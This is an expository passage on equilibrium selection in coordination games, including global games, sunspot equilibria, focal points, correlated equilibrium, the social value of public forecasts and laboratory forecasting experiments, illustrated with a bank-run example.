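The bound on public precision rises only with the square root of private precision. If the standard deviation of private errors is 0.1, a published estimate restores several outcomes once its own standard deviation is below 0.2. If private errors shrink to 0.01, the published estimate needs a standard deviation below 0.063, which is still about six times the private one. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, found that as both kinds of information become ever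 more accurate, the equilibria of the game with common knowledge return whenever the variance of the public error shrinks at more than half the rate of the private one. Nearly perfect information can therefore lead to one outcome or several, depending on how quickly each kind improves.

### Public information that people create themselves

Angeletos and Werning argue that public information is unlikely to stay imprecise while private information improves, because markets turn private information into public information. In their model, people trade a financial asset before deciding whether to attack. Traders with better private information respond to it more strongly, so the asset's price reveals more about the fundamentals to everyone. When errors are small enough, the price is always precise enough to restore several equilibria. They find a similar result when people see a rough public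 measure of what others are doing, such as the length of the queue outside a bank. They note that the news media reported falling bank deposits and a weakening forward rate for the peso throughout 2001, during Argentina's crisis.

Governments also reveal information when they act. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) models a policy maker who knows the fundamentals and can take a costly step to defend a currency or a bank. People draw conclusions from whether the policy maker takes that step. Several equilibria return, because people can coordinate on different responses to the same step. The policy maker may then have to choose whichever policy the public expects.

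Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, accept this and look for predictions that hold in every equilibrium. They assume an outside observer doesn't know which equilibrium people are playing, and that the equilibrium may vary at random. The observer can still predict that weaker governments or currencies will fall more often, and that policy makers will intervene only when their position is neither very weak nor very strong. As the public becomes better informed, interventions should become rare. A policy maker able to commit to a policy before learning its strength could guarantee a single equilibrium, but might want to only if it expected to be strong.

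None of these predictions follows if everyone knows the fundamentals exactly, because then almost any pattern of outcomes is possible. Assuming small private errors is therefore useful even when several equilibria remain. But the predictions are about frequencies over many cases, so a depositor can't use them to tell whether a particular bank of middling strength will fail.

### Open disagreement and visible leaders

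A single outcome can survive a precise public forecast if people openly disagree about how to interpret the situation. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, gives depositors different starting opinions about s. Everyone knows how these opinions are spread across the population, and nobody changes their mind merely because others disagree. If a is again private precision, b is now the precision each person attributes to their own starting opinion, and d is the standard deviation of the opinions, there is a single equilibrium whenever

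√(a/b² + d²) ≥ 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

With no disagreement, d is 0 and this is the earlier condition rearranged. When a is 4 and b is 10, several outcomes are possible if everyone shares the same opinion, but only one is possible if opinions have a standard deviation of 0.35 or more. Disagreement reduces the number of people with moderate views, who might go either way depending on what they expect others to do. If d is above 0.4, there is only one outcome, whatever the precision of private information. Kuhle found that disagreement also helps to produce a single outcome when he adds other kinds of public signal, including prices.

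Kuhle suggests that a published range of exchange-rate forecasts or credit ratings could reveal such disagreement. If depositors trust different newspapers, there might therefore be only one possible outcome instead of the two that exist when they all trust the same newspaper, though that one outcome might still be a bank failure.

*The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2022) describes a public signal that selects the better outcome. A leader who knows v decides first whether to invest in a joint project. The followers, who have only rough estimates of v, see the leader's decision and then make their own. Each investor earns v plus the share of the others who invest, minus 1. If the followers' errors are large enough, the only equilibrium is fully efficient. In it, the leader invests whenever the project is worthwhile if everyone invests, and the followers copy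 the leader.

This works because the leader wants the same thing as the followers and has something to lose, so the leader's decision to invest is good evidence that v is high enough. Followers with poor private information rely on that evidence. Followers with very precise estimates give more weight to those estimates and start worrying about one another again, which makes several outcomes possible again. A large depositor who publicly keeps their savings in the bank might act as a leader. A newspaper that only publishes a forecast has no savings at risk, so its readers have less reason to follow it.

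### Choosing the information instead of the outcome

An economist who uses a global game to select an outcome has to decide what people know and what they think others know. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show how much the selected outcome depends on that decision. They use a variation on Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, which works as follows with the two depositors from before.

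The true value of v is 0.4, so a depositor stays only if the probability that the other stays is above 0.6. At the start, both consider 0.4 and −0.4 equally likely. The first depositor then learns v. If it is 0.4, their computer automatically sends a message to the second depositor's computer, and the two computers then keep confirming each message they receive, including confirmations. Each message has a one-in-two chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

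If the second depositor receives nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that v is −0.4 and the first depositor will withdraw, so the second withdraws. If the first depositor sends a message but receives no confirmation, there is a two-thirds chance that the message got lost and the second depositor will withdraw, so the first withdraws too. The same argument applies after any number of messages, so both always withdraw.

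If we replace −0.4 with 1.2, staying is best at that value whatever the other depositor does. A second depositor who hears nothing then thinks there is a two-thirds chance that v is 1.2 and that the first will stay. The second therefore stays, and by the same chain of reasoning both depositors stay after any number of messages.

After a hundred messages, each depositor in both stories knows that v is 0.4, knows that the other depositor in the pair knows it, and so on for about a hundred layers. An economist who asked about their beliefs could hardly tell the two pairs apart. Yet one pair withdraws and the other stays, because of a possibility that both pairs have already ruled out.

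Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this holds generally. Whenever reasoning from common knowledge leaves several actions open, a small change in what people believe about one another's beliefs can make any one of those actions the only rational one. A public signal can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a published estimate selects one outcome if it is high enough and the other if it is low enough, even though each player's own information is far more accurate. If economists know people's beliefs only approximately, they can rely only on predictions that hold for every rationalizable action, which they could already make without a selection criterion.

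This criticism applies especially to global games, because their conclusions depend on details that are hard to observe. Experimenters can set the precision of each signal in a laboratory, but nobody measures the private errors of a bank's customers. Morris and Shin (2007) list this difficulty among the criticisms of their own approach in their presentation *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*.

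In the first of two main replies, Penta (2013) points out that the theorem allows for each action to be best in some conceivable circumstance, regardless of what others do. In many settings people can safely rule out such circumstances, so testing a prediction against all of them is too severe. If the depositors knew that v could never be high enough to make staying best regardless of what others did, nobody could construct the second e-mail story.

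The other reply concerns what people believed at the start. In both e-mail stories, the depositors initially thought there was a one-in-two chance that v was not 0.4. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris consider only cases in which people were almost certain of the true payoffs at the start. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that under this restriction some information structures still lead both depositors to withdraw, which is the risk-dominant outcome at 0.4, but none forces them to stay. The restriction makes sense if everyone once agreed on the odds, for example because all the depositors had read the same long record of bank failures. Weinstein and Yildiz believe that most real situations have no such starting point, and that people simply have beliefs about the world and one another.

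## Selection by an irrelevant signal: sunspots

Depositors could also settle on a forecast by looking at something unrelated to the bank. Suppose a lamp on the town hall shines red or green each morning at random. If every depositor expects the others to withdraw on red days, each has a good reason to withdraw then too.

Economists call a signal like the lamp a sunspot. The name is a joke about William Stanley Jevons, a Victorian economist who tried to explain the business cycle by the number of dark spots on the sun. *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007) explains that Jevons meant this seriously, and that solar activity may have some small effect on harvests. Karl Shell and David Cass used the word for signals that affect the economy only through what people expect. In slides also titled *Sunspot Equilibrium*, Shell (2015) apologised for a "totally unfair spoof of Jevons" and conceded that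 the name was "too cute for central banks".

Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, call a variable extrinsic if it has no effect on fundamentals, meaning people's tastes, what they own and what they can produce. They say sunspots matter if what somebody consumes depends on an extrinsic variable. In a sunspot equilibrium, sunspots matter and everyone's expectations are correct. Keynesians had long blamed unstable investment on market psychology, while economists who believed in rational expectations replied that investment would be stable if fundamentals were. Cass and Shell showed that market psychology can affect the economy even when people have rational expectations.

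### Red days and green days

Take the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and suppose that it reopens every morning. Everyone expects a run with probability 0.9 on red days and 0.1 on green days. Since f(0.9) = 0.9 and f(0.1) = 0.1, they are right on both. If the lamp is equally likely to show either colour, a typical thousand days look like this:

| Colour | Days | Forecast | Runs |
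|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 500 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Green | 500 | 0.1 | 50 |

These forecasts are calibrated, meaning that runs happen as often as the forecasts imply. A depositor who ignored the lamp and forecast 0.5 every day would also be calibrated, because runs happen on half the days, but the average squared error would be 0.25 instead of 0.09. So once everyone else watches the lamp, anyone who wants to forecast well has to watch it too.

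The lamp's colour predicts runs very well, even though the bank's assets are no different on red and green mornings. If all the depositors stopped looking at the lamp, its colour would no longer predict runs.

The lamp determines which forecast people make on a given day, but nothing in the situation determines which colour signals a run. Depositors could just as well panic on green days, or use the moon as their signal instead. The long-run frequency of runs is also undetermined. If the lamp is red one day in five, runs occur on 26% of days, but a lamp that is red more or less often could produce any figure between 10% and 90%.

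Diamond and Dybvig suggested that a signal of this kind could set off runs in their model. It also explains why people use a fragile bank at all, since nobody would deposit money if they knew that a run was coming. Shell describes work with James Peck in which people deposit anyway because the bad signal is rare. The best contract a bank can offer allows runs if the chance of one is small enough and prevents them if it is large.

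### Fluctuations around a single steady state

The lamp switches depositors between two forecasts that could each last without it. Sunspots can also matter when there is only one steady state. *The Indeterminacy School in Macroeconomics* (Farmer, 2020) describes models in which many self-consistent paths, like the bounded bubbles that McCallum's criterion excludes, lead back to the same steady state. A signal can keep moving people from one path to another.

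Costas Azariadis built a model of this type in 1981. A simplified version has young people who work, save their pay as money and spend it a year later on what the next generation produces. If they expect the next generation to produce a lot, they expect low prices. Their money will then go further, so they work less. Let y be output compared with its normal level, and suppose that

y(t) = −1.5 E[y(t+1)].

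The only steady state is y = 0. If output starts at 10, people can correctly expect −6.7 next year, then 4.4, then −3.0, and so on back to normal.

Now suppose that each year is red or green, and the colour changes five times out of six. Output is 10 in red years and −10 in green years. In a red year, people expect next year's output to be 10 × 1/6 − 10 × 5/6 = −6.7 on average, so they produce −1.5 × −6.7 = 10. The same calculation gives −10 in a green year. Expectations are correct on average in both, and output keeps switching between 10 and −10. Neither level could last without the signal, because people who expected 10 every year would produce −15.

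*Sunspots and Cycles* (Azariadis and Guesnerie, 1986) gives a condition under which sunspot equilibria exist and relates them to regular cycles. Shell says, roughly, that where people can base their expectations on sunspots, they can also base them on the calendar. In the example, output could alternate between odd and even years if people responded less strongly to larger swings.

### Who can insure against the signal

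People dislike this kind of risk, so we might expect them to insure against it. Suppose Ann consumes 10 loaves on red days and 6 on green days, while Ben consumes 6 on red days and 10 on green. The colour does not affect how much bread there is, so the total is always 16. Ann and Ben could instead each have 8 loaves every day, and both would prefer that if they dislike risk and the colours are equally likely.

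Cass and Shell prove that sunspots cannot matter in a competitive economy where everyone can insure against every event and agrees on the odds. In such an economy, no equilibrium can be changed to make everyone better off. But if consumption depended on sunspots, people could all be made better off by each receiving their average consumption across the sunspot outcomes. The proof requires agreement on the odds because if Ann thinks red more likely than Ben does, they will bet on the colour, and their consumption will depend on it.

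Cass and Shell therefore limit who can insure, using a model with two generations. The older generation can trade insurance on the colour before it appears, but the younger is born afterwards, too late to insure against it. Cass and Shell show that this restriction is enough for sunspots to matter, even though a market exists for every kind of insurance.

In Cass and Shell's model, a sunspot equilibrium is always a lottery between outcomes that were possible without the signal, unless some people can insure against it, in which case the equilibrium may include new outcomes. They construct an economy with two older consumers and one younger one that has only one equilibrium in which everyone ignores sunspots, and at least one more in which they don't.

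The proof applies less well to a bank, because a run destroys resources and leaves less to share on red days. A payment on every red day would compensate depositors for their losses, but it would not make staying safer, so they would still withdraw. Deposit insurance does make staying safer, because it protects depositors who stay.

Sceptics have argued that large sunspot fluctuations would make it profitable to sell insurance against them. Azariadis answered that people could then switch to another signal that nobody had insured. Woodford (1987), in *Three Questions about Sunspot Equilibria as an Explanation of Economic Fluctuations*, finds this unsatisfactory, since a signal prominent enough to coordinate a whole population is prominent enough for an insurer to notice. His own, stronger reply is that the insurance needed to stop the fluctuations in Azariadis's model would have to cover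 people before they are born, which no company can sell. Opening every market in which living people could trade would leave the same sunspot equilibria in place.

### How people come to believe in sunspots

Responding to a sunspot makes sense only if many others already do, so it is hard to see how anyone would start. Woodford's *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (1990) offers an explanation. In his model, people suspect that a signal might help them predict inflation. They keep a separate record of what followed each state of the signal, and use the record for the current state as their forecast.

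In the example with red and green years, suppose that output has by chance been one unit lower after red years than after green ones. People who notice this will produce 1.5 units more in red years than in green ones. If the colour changes nine times out of ten, a green year usually follows a red one, so output really will be lower after red years, by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units. This gap is larger than the accidental one, so people respond more strongly once it appears in the records.

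| Strength of response to expected output | Chance that the colour changes | Size of the true gap if people believe in a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.64 |

A belief in the colour grows only if the last figure is above 1. If a coin toss sets the colour, this year's colour carries no information about next year's, so people learn that the pattern was a coincidence and abandon it. They also abandon it if they respond too weakly to expectations. If the believed gap between the colours grows, and responses weaken as the swings get larger, it stops growing once it produces a true gap of the same size. People have then learned a sunspot equilibrium. Whether red years are good or bad depends on the coincidence that started the belief.

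Woodford reports the same pattern in his own model. In some examples, if the money supply grows faster than a critical rate, people learn the steady state. If it grows more slowly, learning drives them away from the steady state, and they can settle on either of two sunspot equilibria.

His signals have only a few possible states. Evans and McGough (2007), in *Representations and Sunspot Stability*, extended the result to all sunspot equilibria of the model, provided people use a forecasting formula of a suitable form. In many models economists have fitted to real economies, however, sunspot equilibria are not stable under learning.

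At the bank, a small coincidence is not enough to make forecasts depend on the lamp. Depositors who keep separate records for red and green days form a separate forecast for each, and each forecast moves to 0.1 unless it starts above 0.6. If runs have a true chance of 0.1, about one town in 36 will have at least two runs on its first three red days. Depositors there could start to expect runs on red days and so make them common. In the other towns, depositors will probably learn to ignore the lamp.

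Enough people also have to watch the same signal. Suppose 3% of depositors never look at the lamp and always forecast 0.1, and the chance of a run is the average of f over everyone's forecasts. The highest self-consistent forecast for the others on red days then falls from 0.9 to 0.79. If 4% never look, it falls to 0.1 and the colour stops mattering. The drop is this sharp because f barely rises above the diagonal between 0.6 and 0.9, but a minimum share of people must watch the signal in Woodford's model too. Woodford accepts that learning does not explain why everyone would pick the same signal out of the many available.

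He suggests the signal may not be wholly irrelevant. Suppose the bank is slightly weaker on red days, which adds 0.001 to the chance of a run at every forecast. The stable self-consistent forecasts for those days are then about 0.102 and 0.903. Depositors have a reason to notice the colour, and their response may be tiny or enormous. A pure sunspot is the limiting case in which the real effect is zero. This brings the theory back towards Jevons, whose sunspots could, if people expected them to, matter far more than their effect on harvests would justify.

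### What a theory of sunspots can predict

If any signal can move the economy in either direction, an economist can explain any panic afterwards by pointing to something that happened just before it. Woodford replies that conventional models also relied heavily on shocks that nobody observed separately. In the large forecasting models of the time, these shocks accounted for more of the variation than the observed causes did.

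He also argues that the theory makes testable predictions about where instability can occur. For example, sunspot runs are possible when banks promise cash on demand without deposit insurance, so economists can compare countries and periods with different rules. One surprising prediction comes from a model in which slower growth in the money supply makes people better off as long as the economy stays in its steady state. Slower growth also makes today's prices more sensitive to expected prices, so it can allow sunspot fluctuations that leave people worse off than they would be with faster growth.

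These predictions concern which economies are vulnerable, so they do not help a depositor predict what will happen tomorrow. Instability without a visible cause is also weak evidence for sunspots. In the model in *Animal Spirits* (Angeletos and La’O, 2010), imperfect communication causes fluctuations unrelated to fundamentals even though the economy has only one equilibrium. Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter controls both the signal and the payoffs.

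Roger Farmer goes further than Woodford, arguing in a text published on the blog Noahpinion (2012) that a model with several equilibria is incomplete until the economist adds an equation for what people believe. He calls this equation a belief function and treats it as a fundamental, like tastes or technology. For the bank, it could be "expect 0.9 on red days and 0.1 on green days". The model then gives one forecast for each day, and data can prove it wrong.

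Farmer describes a test of this approach that he ran with Giovanni Nicolò. They replaced the inflation equation in the standard three-equation New Keynesian model with a belief function in which people expect total money income to grow as fast next year as it did this year. Data from the United States, Britain and Canada favoured their version by a wide margin. Their version also lets unemployment drift without returning to a fixed level, which the standard model rules out. The result is good evidence that unemployment drifts, but weaker evidence that beliefs cause the drift, since permanent changes in fundamentals could cause it too.

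Farmer's other main evidence is that unemployment and share prices move together over long periods. He takes this to mean that confidence in the stock market selects one of many possible unemployment rates. He acknowledges that a conventional economist would say investors are foreseeing changes in fundamentals.

J. W. Mason, quoting Farmer's argument in *Only Ever Equilibrium?*, says he might just call the belief function "a convention". The word matters because economists normally assume that fundamentals stay the same when policy changes, whereas conventions may change too. Farmer says people acquire the belief function by learning from past data or copying their peers. If so, depositors who learned to fear red days before their town had deposit insurance could learn to ignore the lamp afterwards. A belief function estimated from the earlier years would then predict runs that no longer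 happen.

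## Selection by announcement: forecasts as focal points and correlation devices

A published forecast can coordinate depositors in the same way as the lamp on the town hall, with two advantages. Depositors can understand a forecast of 0.9 without the shared convention they need to know which colour of lamp means a run. If everyone reads the same newspaper, each depositor also has good reason to think the others have seen the same forecast. On this view, the self-consistent forecast that comes true is the one that somebody prominent published.

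### What makes an outcome stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) asks how a couple who lose each other in a department store can meet again without having agreed on a place. Each wants to go where the other will go, so they need a place that both find obvious and that each is sure the other finds obvious. A focal point is an outcome that people coordinate on because it stands out to all of them.

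Schelling tried puzzles like this on small, informal groups. When people could win a prize by naming the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 out of 42 chose heads. In another puzzle, voters wanted only to back the winner of a second ballot, and knew that Robinson had won 29 votes in the first, Jones 28 and three others far fewer. Twenty out of 22 voted for Robinson. A one-vote lead is almost no evidence of who is the better candidate, but it gave the voters a way to agree.

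A focal point usually has to be unique as well as conspicuous. When Schelling gave people a map with many houses and one crossroads and asked where they would go to meet a partner, they chose the crossroads. When the map had many crossroads and one house, most chose the house.

A number from a prominent source can become a focal point when nothing else distinguishes it. In one of Schelling's puzzles, a man who has lost $16 and the person who found it must each write down a claim without consulting the other. If the claims add up to more than $16, both get nothing. A respected mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then leaves. All fifteen people who tried the puzzle followed the suggestion. The mediator had no power over them, but they had no better clue than the suggestion to what the other person would write.

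Schelling thought that fact-finding reports often settle disputes more through the specific suggestion they contain than through the facts. A newspaper's forecast of a bank run could therefore come true even if readers doubted that the newspaper knew anything about the bank, as long as they expected one another to act on the forecast.

### Recommendations worth following

Schelling also describes a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. Even the drivers who wait longest do better by obeying, because the alternative is the jam. Robert Aumann worked out what someone in this position can achieve. He introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 and developed it in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987), which includes the following game. Suppose two drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. The table shows what a driver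 earns.

| | Other driver gives way | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 6 | 2 |
| Go | 7 | 0 |

If both drivers give way, they earn 6 each, but this is not an equilibrium because either could earn 7 by going instead. There are two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other gives way.

Now suppose a bystander picks one of three plans, each with probability 1/3: both drivers give way, only the first goes, or only the second goes. The bystander then tells each driver what to do without revealing the other's instruction.

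- A driver whose instruction is to go knows that the other's is to give way. Going earns 7 and giving way earns 6, so the driver goes.
- A driver whose instruction is to give way knows that the other is equally likely to give way or go. Giving way earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so the driver gives way.

Both therefore obey, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone does best by following their instruction if the others follow theirs. The bystander is a correlation device, a source of signals that coordinates the players' actions.

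The device can also be a random draw. Forges and Ray (2024) explain in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* that Aumann's 1974 article used a draw of A, B or C. The first player learns only whether A came up, and the second only whether C did. If the first driver goes only on A and the second only on C, the result is the same as with the bystander. Forges and Ray also report that most people in experiments follow a mediator's recommendations.

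### Forecasts must also come true

The bystander's plan works only because the instructions are private. If the bystander announced publicly that both drivers would give way, each would go, and the announcement would be wrong. A public announcement that one particular driver will go is correct, because the other then does best to give way. If the bystander tosses a coin to decide which driver to name, each driver gets (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 on average. No public signal that always specifies each driver's action can give both drivers a higher average.

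They can do slightly better if they also make random choices of their own. When a driver expects the other to give way with probability 2/3, giving way earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67, and going earns the same, 7 × 2/3 = 4.67. A public forecast that each will give way with probability 2/3 is therefore self-consistent. The drivers' average payoff is still less than 5, and they collide one time in nine.

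Publishing the odds of the private plan would not reproduce it either. Suppose the bystander announces that each of the three plans has a 1/3 chance and gives no private instructions. Each driver again expects the other to give way with probability 2/3, so both may as well choose at random with those odds. But because they choose independently, sometimes both go, which the forecast had ruled out.

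A recommendation must be worth following for the person who receives it. A public forecast must also be self-consistent, which limits it to Nash equilibria or lotteries over them. An announcement can therefore select among existing equilibria but cannot create new ones. Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) also implies this.

This restriction does no harm in the case of a bank. In the earlier two-depositor game, the best outcome, in which both stay and earn 4, is already an equilibrium, so a public announcement can achieve as much as any private message.

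Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, found the same contrast in repeated games. In each round the players forecast one another's actions and choose their best response. If they all use the same deterministic forecasting method, everyone can work out the forecast in advance, so it is in effect public. They then play close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round. If each uses a private, randomized method, only their average play over many rounds approaches an equilibrium, and it is a correlated equilibrium.

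### Why people overweight a public signal

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, calculated how much extra weight people give a public estimate in a model with only one equilibrium. People in the model want their action to be close both to the truth and to what others do, as when investors value a share partly by guessing how others will value it. Each person's best action is

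(1 − r) × their estimate of the truth + r × their estimate of the average action,

where r, between 0 and 1, is how much matching others matters. Everyone sees a published estimate y with precision b, and each person also has a private estimate x with precision a. The only equilibrium is

action = (b y + (1 − r) a x) / (b + (1 − r) a),

so the weight on the published estimate is b / (b + (1 − r) a). Accuracy alone would justify a weight of b / (b + a). If the two estimates are equally precise and r is 0.5, people give the published one a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

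For example, an investor might privately estimate a share's value at 8 when the newspaper's equally precise estimate is 4. The investor's best guess of the true value is then 6. But everyone else has also read the newspaper, so the investor expects their average guess to be 5, halfway between 4 and 6. The investor's estimate of what others expect the average guess to be is 4.5, and each further step of this reasoning gives a figure closer to 4. An investor who cares about matching others therefore moves towards the newspaper's figure, even without thinking it more accurate.

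In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) studied a wider class of models and found that people respond more strongly to public information when they want to match one another. People who want to differ, like the commuters choosing between two roads, respond less strongly to it. Morris and Shin found that these people rely too much on their private information.

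### Whether publication does harm

If the published estimate is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake. Morris and Shin assume that one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so society as a whole benefits only when actions are close to the truth. The table shows the results when r is 0.75 and private precision is 1.

| Precision of published estimate | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
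|---|---|---|---|
| None published | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

A poor public estimate is worse than none, and a good one is better. More generally, a small increase in public precision does harm only if

b/a < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

In a comment on Morris and Shin's paper, Svensson (2006) pointed out that this condition rarely holds. The right-hand side is positive only if r is above 1/2, and it is never more than 1/8. Publishing a more precise estimate can therefore do harm only if the existing one is less than an eighth as precise as a single person's private information. Central banks spend far more on studying the economy than any private investor, and Svensson cited evidence that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. He concluded that Morris and Shin's model actually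 supports transparency.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions in a reply, but added that a widespread mistaken belief may affect both private estimates and the central bank's data. In their example, the bank has two sources, one of which contains an error that also affects everybody's private estimates. Publishing the best combination of the two gives an average squared error of 0.39. Ignoring the source with the shared error makes the published figure less accurate, but lowers the average squared error to 0.35. The result depends on the size of the shared error in the bank's data. Svensson considers half that size more reasonable, and publishing the best combination then reduces the average squared error to 0.20.

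James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's warning becomes much stronger if the central bank also acts on the economy directly. But for the original model, Svensson convincingly replies that people can overreact to a forecast and still be better off for having read it.

### Central banks that steer expectations

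Central banks use announcements to change behaviour as well as to inform people. The economist Alan Blinder observed that they generally control only the overnight interest rate, which directly affects almost nobody. They influence long-term interest rates, share prices and exchange rates mainly by changing what markets expect. Ben Bernanke argued in 2004 that open communication brings investors' expectations of interest rates closer to policymakers' own.

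Morris and Shin think announcements work well when a central bank describes its own intentions, which it knows better than anyone. Announcements are riskier when the bank comments on the right level of share prices, because its opinion will have a large effect even if it has no special knowledge. Poor official data can have similar effects. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile.

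A central bank also looks to markets for evidence about the economy. Morris and colleagues warn that the better the bank becomes at shaping beliefs, the more it "will see merely its own reflection". A newspaper that checked its forecast of a bank run by surveying depositors would have the same problem, since many of them would have taken their opinion from the newspaper.

### Doubted and rival forecasters

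Readers who know that a forecaster is choosing among forecasts may stop believing it. Suppose one bank in twenty is certain to suffer a run, and the newspaper tries to prevent panic by publishing 0.1 for every bank. Readers know about this policy but cannot tell which banks are doomed. Let p now be the chance of a run that readers actually believe, and let f(p) be the resulting chance at a sound bank. Their belief is correct on average if

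p = 0.05 + 0.95 f(p).

The lowest solution is about 0.20, at which sound banks suffer runs 16% of the time. If one bank in ten is doomed, the only solution is 0.92, and about 91% of sound banks suffer runs despite the reassuring forecast. If the newspaper instead published 0.1 only for sound banks, and readers trusted it to do so, only 10% of those banks would suffer runs. A forecaster must therefore avoid predicting calm for doomed banks to keep its power to select the calm outcome.

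Some people may want to prove the forecaster wrong. Foster and Hart describe someone who makes an event happen exactly when its forecast probability is below 50%. The reaction map then jumps from 1 to 0 at 50%, and no forecast is self-consistent. A forecaster who alternated between 49.99% and 50.01% would see the event happen half the time, but would appear accurate only to someone who treated the two forecasts as the same.

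Rival forecasts can also weaken a focal point. Schelling asked pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without communicating, and most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split. He notes that someone who dislikes the obvious outcome can add such "noise".

Suppose half the depositors believe a newspaper that puts the probability of a run at 0.1, and the other half believe a rival that puts it at 0.9. If the chance of a run is the average of f over their beliefs, it is 0.5, so both newspapers are wrong. Disagreement between credit rating agencies could divide investors in the same way. Even a small group that always believes the higher forecast can rule out a low chance of a run. If 8% of depositors always believe the forecast of 0.9, the lowest self-consistent forecast for the rest rises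 from 0.1 to 0.28. At 9%, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.9.

Depositors therefore also have to coordinate on which forecaster to follow. Myerson treats the choice of a political leader as a similar problem. In his account, people let a recognised leader choose among equilibria, and rules can limit that power if everyone would stop recognising a leader who broke them.

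## What people and language models settle on in experiments

The views described so far disagree on four points that experiments can test: whether people find an equilibrium by reasoning or only by correcting their errors; whether, when there are several equilibria, they settle on the one with the highest payoff or the safest one; whether small private errors leave a single outcome where public information leaves several; and whether people follow an irrelevant signal or a public forecast. Because the experimenter chooses the reaction map, they know which forecasts people could have reached as well as the one they did.

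### Reasoning or correcting errors

Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, turned Guesnerie's market into a forecasting game. At the University of Amsterdam, 176 people forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more the closer they came. The price was

60 + s × average forecast + a small random shock,

with s negative, and everybody could see this formula throughout. Some people forecast alone, so that their own forecast set the price. Others forecast in groups of three.

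Learning by averaging past prices leads to the equilibrium for any slope s below 1. Reasoning leads there for a narrower range of slopes, which depends on the size of the group. A lone forecaster only has to solve an equation. In a group of three, a person's own forecast also moves the price, so someone who expects the other two to raise their forecasts by 1 should change their own by 2s/(3 − s). That change is −0.8 when s is −2 and −1.14 when s is −4, so people can deduce the equilibrium in the first case but not in the second.

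Bao and Duffy counted a market as settled once the average forecast came within 3 of the equilibrium and stayed there.

| Slope | Equilibrium price | Groups of three that settled | Average rounds, groups | Lone forecasters who settled | Average rounds, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 | 14 of 14 | 4.4 |
| −0.9 | 31.58 | 10 of 10 | 7.1 | 12 of 12 | 8.2 |
| −2 | 20 | 11 of 11 | 17.3 | 13 of 13 | 8.8 |
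| −4 | 12 | 4 of 10 | 40.9 | 14 of 14 | 5.5 |

(The average of 40.9 counts each group that never settled as taking 51 rounds.)

If people had relied only on reasoning, every group in the first three rows would have started at the equilibrium, but only five of those 31 groups did. If they had only averaged past prices, every group in the last row would have been close to 12 by about the sixth round, whatever its first guess, but six had not settled after 50 rounds. This could happen if people give recent prices too much weight. At a slope of −4, anyone who moves more than 40% of the way towards each new price keeps overshooting.

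All 14 people who forecast alone settled at the same slope, so the arithmetic did not cause the groups to fail. They failed where each person had most reason to worry about what the other two would do, as Guesnerie's test predicts.

About 27% of participants named the equilibrium price in the first round, 29% followed the averaging rule closely, and the remaining 44% did neither. Only nine people repeated the last price. An earlier draft, Bao and Duffy's *Adaptive vs. Eductive Learning* (2014), concluded that adaptive learning better predicts whether a market settles. The published version adds the slope of −4, at a referee's suggestion, and describes a mixture of adaptive and eductive learning.

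People can also learn an equilibrium when they know the form of the forecasting rule but not its parameter values. In Bao, Dai and Duffy's *Least Squares Learning?* (2024), participants had 50 periods to find these values. The equilibrium was E-stable, and 97.8% of participants ended up forecasting prices close to it.

These experiments suggest that people usually reach equilibrium by learning, and that Guesnerie's condition helps identify where learning may fail. They cannot show how people choose among several equilibria, because each market had only one. Participants in Bao and Duffy's experiment could earn at most half a euro a round, so some may not have thought it worth working out the answer. A pension fund manager has more reason to think hard, but isn't shown the reaction map as the participants were.

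### The better outcome or the safer one

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) asked people to choose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each person therefore earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7, and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. Agreement on any of the seven numbers is an equilibrium. A person who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10 cents.

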